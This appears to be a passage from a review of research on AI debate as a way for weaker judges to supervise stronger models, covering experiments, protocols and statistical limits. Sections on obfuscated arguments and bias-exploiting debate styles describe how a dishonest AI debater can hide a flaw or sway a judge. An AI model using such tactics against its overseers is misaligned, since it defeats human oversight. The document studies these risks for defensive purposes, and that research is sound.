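The improvement is statistically significant, but part of the contrast with consultancy is because the people who saw debates started out less accurate. Their final accuracy was only about nine percentage points higher than the consultancy group's, a difference that chance could explain with fewer than a hundred people in each group. Commercial AI models that judged the same debates without any planted belief were already right about 85% of the time or more, and only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. That fits the idea that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks. The two gaps are also hard to separate outside a laboratory, because someone who has never heard of a technology lacks both the facts about it and the training to reason about them.

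### A weak opponent

Most of these experiments compare debate with consultancy, which may be too easy to beat. Suppose a judge believes an adviser 90% of the time when his answer is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. If the experimenters assign him a wrong answer half the time, she will be right in 90% of the cases where his answer is right and 40% of the cases where it is wrong, or 65% overall. Now suppose he chooses his own answer, chooses correctly 88% of the time, and is as convincing as before. She will be right in 0.88 × 90% + 0.12 × 40% of cases, or 84%. Her score rises by 19 points only because he argues for a wrong answer less often. A debate in which she scored 75% would therefore beat the first kind of consultancy but not the second.

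In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) made this criticism and proposed the second kind of adviser as the standard comparison. Roger described ordinary consultancy as a one-round debate with one side removed at random, so unsurprisingly it usually does worse than debate. In open consultancy, developers train the adviser to be as convincing as possible and let it choose which answer to defend. If the truth is easier to argue convincingly than a falsehood, even an adviser with bad motives will learn to choose the truth. Roger gave a 70% probability that open consultancy would beat debate on QuALITY.

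Michael and colleagues meant consultancy to represent the worst case of training on human approval, in which people cannot tell true answers from false ones, and they wanted the judge to start with even odds, as she does in a debate. One reply to Roger was that a judge who knows her adviser is usually right may stop checking. If supervisors then concentrate on the cases where the adviser is likely to be wrong, the odds move back towards even. Another reply was that truth may have no advantage when nobody argues back. A non-expert might accept a plausible proof that the square root of 3 is rational, or a proof that it is irrational, but she cannot accept both once she has seen them together.

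Kenton and colleagues tested part of this. They looked at the consultancies in which the adviser was defending the answer it would have chosen itself. On the tasks with a hidden article, that answer was correct 88% of the time, and judges were more accurate with this adviser than with a debate in which one side defended the same answer. But the judges were about equally convinced whether the adviser's answer was right or wrong, and when it was wrong, they did much better with a debate. Kenton and colleagues had not trained the adviser to persuade, so this was not a full test of Roger's prediction.

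Which result matters more depends on the purpose. Trusting a good adviser may be the best way to get the most right answers today. But when the verdicts are used to train the adviser, its mistakes matter more, because it is rewarded for every mistake the judge approves. An opponent is therefore more valuable during training.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found a similar pattern with 192 people who knew that their AI adviser was usually right (its accuracy was 75%). Half of them read arguments the adviser had written for both answers before questioning it. Reading these gave no overall advantage, but it did make people more accurate when the adviser was wrong. The adviser was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, so even a ten-point gain on those questions would add only 2.5 points to overall accuracy.

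People can do better with the help of a single AI adviser that has no assigned side, but this may not be because their questions draw out the evidence. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found that people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than people alone, and better than the assistant alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who went beyond one exchange were less likely to be right. They suggested a simpler explanation, that people answered the questions they knew and trusted the assistant on the rest. That strategy stops working when the assistant knows everything the person knows.

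### Two advisers who never meet

Neither kind of consultancy can show whether debate's advantage comes from hearing both sides or from letting the sides answer each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) included a third kind that can, double consultancy, in which the judge hears one adviser for each answer but the advisers do not respond to each other.

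| Procedure | Judge right, easier questions | Judge right, harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Two advisers who do not respond to each other | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Hearing a second adviser accounted for almost all of debate's advantage over a single adviser on the easier questions, and for 5.3 of the 9 points on the harder ones. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges did best after only one or two rounds, and Kenton and colleagues found no difference between one round and three. Both results also suggest that much of the advantage comes from hearing a second adviser.

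This weakens the hope that questioning will expose lies, but it gives some support to Devlin's argument. His two searchers start from opposite ends of the field and don't need to speak to each other. If most of debate's benefit comes from having someone look for evidence on each side, it comes from the part of debate that his argument describes. It still doesn't follow that the searchers have to be prejudiced.

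### A fair test of Devlin's claim

None of these AI experiments compares two partisans with two neutral searchers who have the same opportunities, as Lind and colleagues did with law students in 1973. Their closest equivalent to a neutral searcher is a judge who reads the text herself. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, every judge model did better with the whole article than with a debate about it, even though the debaters were often stronger models. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 Turbo was right 92.5% of the time with the story and 75.6% of the time with a debate. But Parrish and colleagues' workers, who had only 90 seconds with the story, did better when partisans had picked out passages for them. Reading the text worked better than a debate when the judge had plenty of time, and partisans helped when she had very little, so these results show the value of time but not whether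 prejudice helps a search.

A better test would give the debaters more text to search. A modern model can easily read a 5,000-word story at once, so a debater can choose what to quote without having to search. The experimenters could instead use an archive of several thousand documents and limit how many each searcher may open, which would give partisans room to search harder. The experimenters would compare two partisans with at least three alternatives, each with the same total budget and the same limit on what the judge may read.

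| Alternative to two partisans | Instructions | What the comparison would test |
|---|---|---|
| One neutral searcher with the whole budget | Report whatever bears on the question | Devlin's claim as he stated it |
| Two neutral searchers | The same | Whether the gain comes only from a second searcher |
| Two neutral searchers, one starting from each answer | Look first for support for that answer, but report everything | Whether prejudice adds anything to opposite starting points |

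The third alternative matters most because it removes only the prejudice. The neutral searchers would need an incentive to work hard. In an experiment, the researchers know the right answers, so they can reward a neutral model whenever the judge gets the question right. A developer who doesn't know the answer can't do this, which is the main practical reason for using partisans. The experiment would still show how much a developer gives up by using partisans.

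People who had studied the whole archive would mark the decisive documents beforehand. The experimenters could then record how often somebody opened a decisive document, how often it reached the judge, and how often the judge was right. The judge's accuracy alone wouldn't separate finding evidence from disclosing it, and two partisans might open the decisive document more often than two neutral searchers but show it to the judge less often. To measure how often partisans withhold evidence, the experimenters could sometimes let only the side it hurts open the document, as with Frankel's tape recordings.

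The experiment would have to be large. If the decisive document reached the judge in 80% of cases with two partisans and 75% with two neutral searchers, it would take about 1,100 questions for each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Michael and colleagues collected 154 human debates in about six months. The larger experiment is now quite feasible with AI searchers and an AI judge for most of the verdicts.

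## Are two copies of one model evenly matched?

Philadelphia's murder defendants got a better or worse lawyer depending on their place in a clerk's log. AI debate seems to avoid that problem because a developer can have two copies of one model argue against each other. *How to Avoid Debate* lists the assumption that debaters are equally able as one that may be unrealistic, and using two copies is the obvious way to satisfy it.

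Two copies of a model are equally skilled, but a debate between them can still be unfair because one side of the question may be easier to argue. Copies are also more likely than different models to overlook the same things, and when they do, a second searcher adds little.

### What unequal skill costs

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, set four models of different strengths against each other. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash debated 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion before a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one version, both debaters wrote at the same time, and each pair argued every question twice, switching sides, so that no model could benefit from getting the easier side. o3 won more than 70% of the time, and Gemini 2.0 Flash won clearly less than half the time.

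These questions have no agreed answers, so the experiment cannot show how often a mismatch leads the judge to a wrong one, but a rough calculation gives some idea. Suppose the honest side wins 80% of debates between equals (odds of 4 to 1), and one debater is strong enough to win 70% of debates in which neither side has an advantage (odds of 7 to 3). If the odds multiply, as in the Elo ratings used in chess, the honest side wins 90% of debates when it has the stronger debater and 63% when the liar does. The average is 77%, only three points below the figure for equals, but the judge does much worse when the stronger debater is lying.

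Using copies removes that drop, at least at first, but the copies may become unequal if developers train them for different roles and one, such as a critic, comes to dominate. Speaking order also matters. Carro and colleagues' judge favoured the second speaker in nearly every pairing when that speaker could read the first one's argument before answering. This supports OpenAI's suggestion of having both sides speak at once, even when the debaters are identical.

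### One copy argues against its own answer

Two copies of a model will usually give the same answer to a question. If they then debate it, one copy defends that answer and the other has to attack it.

Carro and colleagues tested how a model's prior beliefs affect its debating. They asked four models 300 questions, five times each, and then asked again in different words. They dropped more than half of the questions because at least one model's answer changed with the wording. They treated each model's stable answers to the remaining questions as its prior beliefs. All four models were more persuasive when they defended their own answer than when they argued against it.

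GPT-5 then compared arguments that the same model had written for both sides, without knowing which side the model favoured. It rated the arguments against the model's own answer as clearer, more relevant and richer in evidence. So the models wrote better arguments for the side on which they won less often. Carro and colleagues suggested that lying takes more effort and produces more elaborate arguments, as it does in people. Because the models won more often when defending their own answers, they saw support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

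A simpler explanation is that the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, already agreed with the debaters. On average, it chose the same side of a question in 84.5% of its verdicts, even though the debaters changed from one verdict to the next. If its own opinion usually matched that of the four debaters, they would win more often with their own answers however well they argued. Carro and colleagues acknowledged that the judge's prior beliefs probably played a substantial part. The experiment is good evidence that the side a model argues matters a great deal, but it does little to show that models struggle to argue for something they don't believe. Using a judge that disagreed with the debaters would test this better.

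Whatever the cause, a debate between copies puts the copy that opposes their shared answer at a disadvantage. This helps the judge when the shared answer is right and misleads her when it is wrong. Suppose the copy defending the shared answer wins 70% of the time, whether or not that answer is right. The judge will then be right on 70% of the questions the model gets right, but on only 30% of those it gets wrong, which are the ones where a supervisor most needs help. Having the copies swap sides makes no difference, because they are identical.

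OpenAI's rule that debaters may choose their own answers removes this handicap only if they defend what they believe. Carro and colleagues found that models often argued the judge's side when told that the judge's opinions conflicted with their own answer, but rarely switched when the judge wasn't described. Two copies that are both trying to win might therefore both choose the answer the judge seems likely to favor, leaving the other answer undefended.

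### Copies that overlook the same things

If two searchers' misses are correlated, the probability that both miss a fact is p² + ρp(1−p). In a debate, the more useful number is the probability that Bob misses a flaw that Alice has already missed in her own argument. Dividing the formula by p, the probability that Alice misses the flaw, gives p + ρ(1−p). If each debater misses 30% of flaws and the correlation is 0.8, this comes to 86%. Bob therefore catches only 14% of Alice's honest mistakes, although he catches 70% of flaws in general.

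But similarity helps Bob when Alice is lying. If she knows about the flaw and hopes he will miss it, the probability that he sees it too is (1−p) + ρp, or 94% with the same numbers.

| Correlation between the debaters' misses | Bob notices a flaw that Alice missed | Bob notices a flaw that Alice knows about |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 85% |
| 0.8 | 14% | 94% |
| 1 | 0% | 100% |

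These correlations are illustrative, not measured, but the pattern does not depend on their exact values. Copies are good at exposing each other's lies but often miss each other's honest mistakes. Devlin's argument is about what searchers miss, so the missed mistakes are the more serious problem when applying it to AI debate.

A developer could give Bob's role to a different model. Suppose that model is weaker and misses half of all flaws, but independently of Alice. It would catch 50% of her honest mistakes, compared with 14% for a copy, but only 50% of her lies, compared with 94%. It would also argue less well than Alice when they disagreed. Equal skill and independent judgment are therefore partly in conflict, so a developer might want Alice to face both a copy and a different model.

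Models from different companies may not be independent either. When a dilemma forced a choice between obeying the law and keeping a promise, the models in Carro and colleagues' study consistently chose the law. This shows that models from three companies can lean the same way, though it isn't a shared mistake, because the question has no agreed answer. If they all gave the same wrong answer to a question that had a correct one, a debate between any two of them would be unlikely to expose the mistake.

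Assigning the copies opposite answers may reduce the overlap, because each copy then reads the same material for a different purpose. This part of Devlin's argument suits AI debate best. A copy told to argue that a warehouse fire was an accident will look into the wiring, even if both copies would have thought of arson first. But because the assignment only redirects attention, it can't supply knowledge that the model lacks.

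### Arguments with a flaw that neither side can find

In the cases so far, Alice either knows where the flaw in her argument is or doesn't know there is one. She may also know that her conclusion is false without knowing which step is wrong. Bob is her copy, so he probably won't know either, and then he will have no specific flaw to show the judge.

Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that human debaters can bring this about on purpose. Their debaters argued about physics problems, such as those involving icebergs or a ball on a string. Each debater broke an answer into smaller claims, and the debate moved to one of them, repeating the process until it reached something the judge could decide. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an obfuscated argument, one that both sides knew was wrong but in which neither could find the error. As far as they could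 tell, this was possible for every physics question they were studying.

Their recipe is to support the false answer with a claim that sounds reasonable and has about an even chance of being true. Suppose Alice has to defend the false claim that a bridge is safe. She picks something that neither debater can find out, such as whether the ground under one pier is firm. She then claims that the ground is firm, and that if it is firm, the bridge is safe. In logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So if the ground is firm, Alice's second claim is false, and if it isn't, only her first is false. Bob knows that one claim is false but not which. Alice can then defend each claim in the same way, using another uncertain statement. The number of claims doubles each round, reaching 128 after seven rounds, and exactly one of them is always false.

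In the prime-counting game, Bob always knew which half of the range contained the lie, but he may not know this if the question is whether an enormous number is prime. A quick test may show both debaters that the number has factors, although no known method for ordinary computers can find them in a reasonable time. Alice can claim that there is no factor in the lower half of the range where the smallest one must lie, and none in the upper half. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but he would have to find the factor to say which.

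Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all of which must be true for the conclusion to follow. One is false, and neither debater can find it. Bob can't check all 100, because each step summarizes a lot of work that nobody has written down. If the judge has time to investigate only one step and picks it at random, she has a 1% chance of catching the false step. She would have to investigate 95 steps to have a 95% chance.

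A heavy penalty for getting caught may not make up for such poor odds, because judges make mistakes too. If this judge is wrong about 1% of the steps she checks, she will reject a sound argument 1% of the time and the obfuscated one 1.98% of the time. The penalty would fall on honest debaters about half as often as on liars, and training would have to rely on that small difference.

Honest arguments can also look just like obfuscated ones. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two honest arguments, in which the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater. They thought requiring that much certainty was probably unreasonable. A judge who is 99% sure of each of 100 independent steps should be only about 37% sure that all of them are true. If Alice is honest, Bob can say that her argument must contain a mistake he can't find, which is exactly what an honest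 Bob would say about an obfuscated argument.

Bob might try to persuade the judge that nobody could be expected to find the flaw in an argument like Alice's. Barnes and Christiano thought this could work for the number with unknown factors, because Bob could explain that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. They saw no similar feature in the physics arguments that he could point to. An experienced physicist may know the right answer from seeing hundreds of similar problems, and that experience is hard to turn into steps a layperson can check.

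Equal skill does not make the debaters evenly matched, because their tasks take different amounts of work. Alice only needs a supply of plausible claims whose truth is uncertain, while Bob has to work out whether they are true. If better training lets both debaters settle harder claims, Alice can switch to claims that are harder still. Even a vague suspicion helps Bob, though. If he can narrow the flaw down to five steps out of 100, a judge who investigates one of the five catches it 20% of the time.

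Barnes and Christiano gave examples but no success rate, and their debaters were people, so it is unclear how often trained AI debaters would use this tactic. But the human debaters found it while arguing in ordinary language, without special mathematics, which is a reason to expect that models rewarded for winning could find it too. Theorists have since proposed three sets of rules to deal with it.

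### Making Alice write everything out

The simplest of these is doubly-efficient debate, from Brown-Cohen and colleagues. In its most powerful form, Alice writes out her whole argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. Bob reads it and points to one step he says is wrong. The judge looks only at that step and whatever it directly relies on. If the step is correct, Alice wins. Otherwise, Bob wins.

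This defeats the 100-step argument if Alice has to replace each step with the work it stands for. Bob can then check everything with about as much effort as doing the reasoning himself, so Alice can't hide an error. The honest debater wins even against a liar with unlimited computing power, so the two sides don't have to be equal.

Debate also takes very little of the judge's time. *Debate is efficient with your time* describes an idealised case in which Alice writes down the result of every elementary operation in a computation. With a million operations, the judge reads at most 23 bits, 20 to learn which operation Bob has challenged and three to check it, but Bob has to be able to check all million.

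An able opponent is hard to replace. *How to Avoid Debate* cites a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no method with a single adviser can work for every task that depends on human judgment. If the result depends on all of those judgments being right, a judge with only one adviser would have to check them all herself. When Bob can check them for her, she needs to check only one.

The rules demand more when people disagree about a step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a research review on whether caffeine helps students learn. Suppose Alice leaves out a study because it has a clear flaw. She must state how likely a person is to agree, say 75%. If Bob challenges her, the judge puts the question to human raters, and Alice wins if about 75% of them agree.

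This version works well only if small errors in those percentages cannot add up to a large error in the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number K. If every percentage is off by at most one point, the probability of reaching the conclusion can be off by up to K points. The number of human ratings grows with K², so the method saves work only if K is much smaller than the square root of the number of steps. If an argument has 100 steps that must all hold, K is about 100 and K² is about 10,000, so having people judge every step would be far easier.

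The number of ratings in this version is fixed, but it is large even when K is small. With the constants in the 2023 paper, a K of 1 requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues were proving how the required work grows, so they did not need to keep the constants low. If people always agree about each step, one rating is enough.

The main case not covered is an argument too long to write out. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* points out that an AI defending a large change to a computer program would have to document how and why every piece of it works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. The theorem also assumes that an honest debater can accurately predict how people would judge each step, and this assumption rules out shared blind spots. After training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would trust Alice's output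 as long as Bob raises no objection. But if Bob is a copy of Alice who notices only 14% of her honest mistakes, his silence is weak evidence that her output is correct.

### Asking Bob for probabilities

Prover-estimator debate, first published in 2025 and revised in July 2026, keeps the shorter arguments but no longer asks Bob to find the flaw. Alice gives an answer and Bob estimates the probability that it is right. The debate then goes through several rounds:

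- Alice says whether Bob's latest estimate is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim in dispute into smaller claims.
- Bob estimates how likely the smaller claims are to be true, including how they depend on each other.
- Alice earns points if Bob's new estimates are inconsistent with his previous one in the direction she predicted, and loses points if they are inconsistent in the other direction.
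- Alice chooses which of the smaller claims to examine next.

In the last round, the judge decides one small claim, and the rules compare Bob's estimate with her verdict.

In the 100-step example, Bob can say that exactly one step is false and that each step is equally likely to be the false one. He then gives every step a 99% chance of being true and the whole argument no chance at all, which fairly states what he knows. To gain an advantage, Alice has to find a step he is badly wrong about. If she says that 99% is too low for some step, she gains only 0.01 if the judge finds the step true and loses 0.99 if it is the false one, so on average she gains nothing. Bob is no longer penalized for not knowing where the flaw is, because Alice doesn't know either.

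But a dishonest Bob can say the same about a sound argument. An honest Alice knows that all 100 steps are true, but she can show only that one of his estimates was too low by 0.01, so she can hardly do better than the liar. The theorem therefore protects an honest Alice only if her argument is stable. This means that if Bob's estimate for each smaller claim is off by at most ε, the probability of getting the larger claim wrong is at most s × ε, where s is the argument's sensitivity. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, and the question is whether most of them did, s is 4. If 100 steps must all be true, s is 100.

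An honest Alice whose argument is sufficiently stable, and who can answer every claim in it, is guaranteed at least a known average reward, whatever Bob does. Some Bob with a limited amount of extra computation can hold a dishonest Alice to a lower reward, even if her argument is unstable and neither of them can find its flaw. Instability can therefore make an honest Alice lose a debate she should have won, but it does not help a dishonest Alice win.

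This guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so the judge may still be misled on a particular one. The reward for honesty also shrinks quickly as debates get longer. If the sensitivity is s and Alice breaks a claim down d times, the guaranteed reward is 1/s^(d+1) of the largest amount at stake in the final round. With a sensitivity of 4 and three divisions, that is 1/256. And if Alice divides a claim into q smaller ones, the bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is about a billion for ten claims. She can't avoid these problems by dividing the 100 steps into pairs, and then pairs of pairs. Each division has a sensitivity of only 2, but she needs seven of them, and together their sensitivities multiply to 2⁷, or 128.

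Also, the proof only shows that a suitable Bob exists. It constructs him with a procedure that requires the right answers, so nobody could run it on a question whose answer was in doubt. Training would have to find him some other way. The main theorem has already needed one repair, because an earlier preprint defined stability incorrectly.

Under these rules, the debaters are no longer evenly matched. Alice and Bob have different jobs, and Bob may need more computation. The paper also recommends giving Bob several training updates for each one Alice gets, so that Alice learns from debates against an opponent who has already adapted to her. Two identical copies with equal training would therefore not fit the theory.

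### Letting Bob reject fragile arguments

Li and colleagues later published simpler rules for the same class of problems. Alice divides her claim into smaller ones and says whether each is true. Bob calculates the sensitivity of her argument. If it exceeds a limit agreed in advance, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks one of the smaller claims at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and Alice must defend it in the same way. After an agreed number of rounds, a person judges the claim they have reached.

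To calculate the sensitivity, Bob considers every set of answers that would overturn the conclusion if all its answers were reversed. He gives each set a weight, so that the weights of the sets containing any one answer add up to at most 1. The sensitivity is the largest total weight he can reach. In the 100-step argument, reversing any single answer overturns the conclusion, so each answer forms its own set with a weight of 1, and the total is 100. The sensitivity is the same quantity s that measures stability in prover-estimator debate.

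If Alice's claim is false, one round leads Bob to a false smaller claim with probability at least 1/s. The table lists this probability for several arguments, assuming a large number of papers.

| What Alice says | Sensitivity | Chance that Bob picks a false claim, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Most papers agree, because 90% do | 2.25 | 44% |
| Most papers agree, because two-thirds do | 4 | 25% |
| Most papers agree, because 55% do | 11 | 9% |
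| All 100 steps are true | 100 | 1% |

Over d rounds with sensitivity s, the chance of catching Alice is at least 1/s^d. With a sensitivity of 4 and three rounds, that is 1 in 64, so about 190 repeated debates would catch her with 95% probability. If each division had 99 parts, the complete argument would contain 970,299 small claims, and repeating the debate would take far less work than checking them all. With a sensitivity of 100 and one round, reaching the same probability would take about 300 debates, which is more work than checking the 100 steps.

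The guarantee for honest debaters is stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate because it holds for each question, not just on average. An honest Alice always wins if she can answer every smaller claim and has an argument within the limit. Bob only has to understand how the parts of her argument fit together well enough to do the calculation. He doesn't need to know which claims are false or be as clever as Alice.

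Li and colleagues also proved that no other rules can do much better under the same assumptions. If every division of an argument has a sensitivity of at least s, and the small claims at the end are all different questions, any method that is right 95% of the time needs at least 0.9 × s^d human judgments. For the 100-step argument, that minimum is 90. It counts both the judgments that Bob predicts for himself and those the judge makes, and it applies even if Bob is honest and can see the whole argument.

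The proof treats human judgment as a black box that returns one answer at a time. A real debater may know more than those answers, just as an experienced programmer reviewing code has a good idea of where bugs tend to be before testing anything. Li and colleagues leave open whether Bob could get around the limit by using his ability to solve the same problems as Alice. That ability is the whole advantage of an equally skilled opponent, and their rules make no use of it.

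For now, none of these methods helps in practice with a true argument that is too long to write out and depends on every step. The inventors of prover-estimator debate hope that most such arguments will be mathematical. The debaters could then prove the mathematical parts in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and debate only the claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. This would not cover a plan to evacuate a hospital, which might fail if any one of a hundred arrangements went wrong and which nobody could turn into a formal proof.

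## Can a weaker judge tell which side is right?

The rules for dealing with obfuscated arguments all end with a judge ruling on one small claim, and the theorems assume that she rules correctly. In most experiments her task is harder, because she must read several pages of argument and choose between two complete answers. The result depends heavily on how well she chooses. In the receipt example, a judge who recognised a decisive fact only one time in five was right in 60% of cases, even if every fact reached her.

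### Judges who start out wrong

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that human judges' accuracy on questions about little-known technologies rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debates, while a single consultant did not help. The percentages fit 92 judges, with 38 right before the debate and 53 right after it. But about half of the improvement only brought the judges up to the 50% expected from tossing a coin. The other half could be luck, since 53 heads in 92 tosses is not unusual.

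The evidence looks stronger when we include a second set of people, who read the same kind of debate and then discussed it in a group. After reading a debate, the two sets together were right 61.3% of the time, which is very unlikely to be luck with about 200 people. Judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right more often, 74% of the time. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy only to 75% and left just 27.6% of the verdicts. If a supervisor discarded the less confident verdicts, about a quarter of the remaining ones would still be wrong.

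Few people care whether supersonic airliners ever existed, so a false belief about them may be easy to give up. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested a subject on which people hold firm views. Copies of GPT-4o argued over claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. The 68 human judges, half with mainstream views of the pandemic and half with sceptical ones, could question the debaters. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies.

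Most of this advantage came from the mainstream judges, who were right 71% of the time after a debate and 56% after a consultancy. For the sceptics the figures were 69% and 64%, a difference that chance could explain. The reported percentages also show how debate helped the mainstream judges:

| Mainstream judges | After a debate | After a consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Started wrong, switched to the right answer | 43% | 42% |
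| Started right, switched to the wrong answer | 13% | 36% |

Debate was no better than a lone consultant at correcting mainstream judges who were wrong. Its advantage came entirely from misleading fewer of the judges who were already right. We would expect this when an opponent answers a misleading consultant, and the advantage depends on how often the consultant is misleading. The experimenters gave the consultant the wrong side about half the time.

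The consultancies also show that these judges could sometimes tell good arguments from bad ones without an opponent's help. When the consultant contradicted a judge's first answer, the judge gave in 75% of the time if the consultant was right and 51% if the consultant was wrong.

Judges were overconfident after both procedures, but less so after a debate. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a judge's stated probability and the truth, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so judges' stated probabilities after a consultancy were less accurate than that.

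### Arguments that appeal to the judge's biases

The debaters in those two experiments had no instructions to exploit weaknesses in human judgment. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested what happens when one side does. Each of 369 people read a single debate about a detective story with a known solution. One debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used a style aimed at one of four biases:

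- Anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever comes first.
- Fallacy oversight, the tendency to miss errors in logic.
- Pro-jargon bias, the tendency to trust language that sounds technical or professional.
- Verbosity bias, the tendency to prefer the longer answer.

The style sometimes accompanied the right accusation and sometimes the wrong one, so Liu and colleagues could separate its effect from the effect of being right. On average, it moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual styles ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but none was statistically significant alone because only a fraction of the participants saw each style. The experiment gives no reason to think that one style works better than another. The altered debates had already swayed at least one AI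 judge, so typical jargon or padding probably has a smaller effect.

Participants who correctly named the side using the style chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Spotting the style may have protected them, but Liu and colleagues asked about bias only after the verdict, and people who had just rejected an argument may have been more willing to call it biased. Either way, only 30% of participants correctly named the side using the style.

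Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Participants identified the culprit 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first, and 41% when the accuser spoke second. If the two arrangements were equally common, participants were right about 52% of the time, hardly better than guessing. They chose the first speaker about 59% of the time even when that speaker was wrong. However, there were only four stories, and the order of speakers was fixed within each, so the first speaker may have had the more suspicious-looking suspect. The AI judge that Carro and colleagues used in 2025 tended to favour the second speaker, so a designer cannot correct for order by assuming that every judge has the same bias. Running each debate in both orders, as OpenAI suggested, is safer.

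Of the 242 people who explained their verdicts, those who concentrated on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, while those who relied on other things, such as motive or opportunity, were right 46% of the time. This fits the earlier finding by Khan and colleagues that quotations from a story helped judges more than the arguments around them. But the stories with good physical evidence may also have been easier to solve. Telling half the judges in a new experiment to look for physical evidence would show whether doing so makes them more accurate.

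### Why the human results are compatible

The first two experiments compared the same people before and after a debate, whereas Liu and colleagues compared different debates about the same facts. A judge can do better with a debate than without one and still favour the wordier side. The two effects are similar in size, which should worry a designer. Debate raised accuracy on the COVID-19 claims by 6.9 points, to 70.1%. If only the dishonest debater used a style worth 8.6 points, accuracy would fall to 61.5%, slightly below where the judges started. If both debaters used it equally well, the effects would roughly cancel. This is only a rough guide, because the 8.6-point figure comes from detective stories rather than medical claims.

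The tasks also required different kinds of judgment. When the judge was assessing a technology she had never heard of, or a claim about masks, a debater could often help her by supplying a fact. In the detective stories, she had to decide which of two interpretations the facts supported, and she did little better than chance. Supervising a very capable AI system will often require this second kind of judgment. Four stories are too few to show that people are generally bad at it, and not every wrong verdict is the judge's fault, since the honest side in Michael and colleagues' debates often failed to use its evidence well. But none of these experiments shows that people can reliably tell which of two skilled debaters has reasoned correctly.

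Judges may also have beliefs about the AI system itself. Recchia and colleagues asked 106 freelancers to check an AI system's answers to questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The freelancers could research each answer online for as long as they needed. After this research, they were more confident in the system's answers, even when the answers were wrong. In a preliminary experiment with 192 people, the AI system alone was right 75% of the time. People who questioned it were right 69% of the time, and people who also read its arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, so both groups would have done at least as well by accepting its answers.

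Debate has an advantage here if the judge doesn't know which answer the system would give by itself. She then has nobody to defer to, so she has to consider the arguments. The advantage disappears if she can guess which side the system favours, as she could if she had already seen the plan or program being debated.

### AI judges that already know the answer

A developer who needs millions of verdicts will have to use AI judges for nearly all of them. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that people judged better than AI models in every procedure they tried, but that is no longer generally true. On the COVID-19 claims, GPT-4o was right after 69.8% of debates, almost exactly as often as people. When told to judge as a person with a particular background and set of beliefs, it was right after up to 78.5% of debates, although both debaters were also GPT-4o.

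A debate between two strong debaters can make a weak judge less accurate. In the experiment on little-known technologies, the smallest judge, Gemma-3-4B, was right 72.3% of the time before the debates and 47.5% after them. The commercial AI judges already got most of the answers right before the debates. Gemini 3 Flash had little room to improve and went from 92.9% to 96.0%, a change that could be due to chance.

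The experimenters also instructed AI judges to start from a true or false belief about each topic, to put them in the same position as the human judges. The results varied by model:

| Judge | All judgments | Judges given a false belief |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.3% → 60.1% | 3.5% → 20.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.5% → 52.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.3% → 50.8% | 13.1% → 8.1% |

After reading a debate, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 defended the false belief more often than before. But they had been instructed to answer from a certain point of view and also to change their minds if the debate gave them good enough reasons, and doing both may be hard for a model. The results in the table probably reflect how each model plays an assigned role more than how it would treat its own mistake.

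### When a critic helps

Programming problems and logic puzzles avoid this difficulty, because an AI judge can be truly unable to solve them and a computer can check the answers. Elasky and colleagues used 976 problems from programming contests and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring a rule from a few coloured grids and applying it to a new one. One copy of the stronger model wrote a solution and defended it. A second copy, the critic, agreed or disagreed, and the weaker model judged whether the solution was correct.

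The judges were scored by macro-F1, which is the average of two F1 scores, one for the wrong solutions and one for the correct ones. The F1 score for wrong solutions combines how many of them a judge catches with how often it is right when it calls a solution wrong. The score for correct solutions is calculated the same way. If 80% of the solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything is 80% accurate but useless. Its F1 is 0.89 on the correct solutions and 0 on the wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is about 0.44.

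| Task | Stronger model (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Gain from a critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | 14.0, or 7.3 with a simpler prompt |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | 14.0 |
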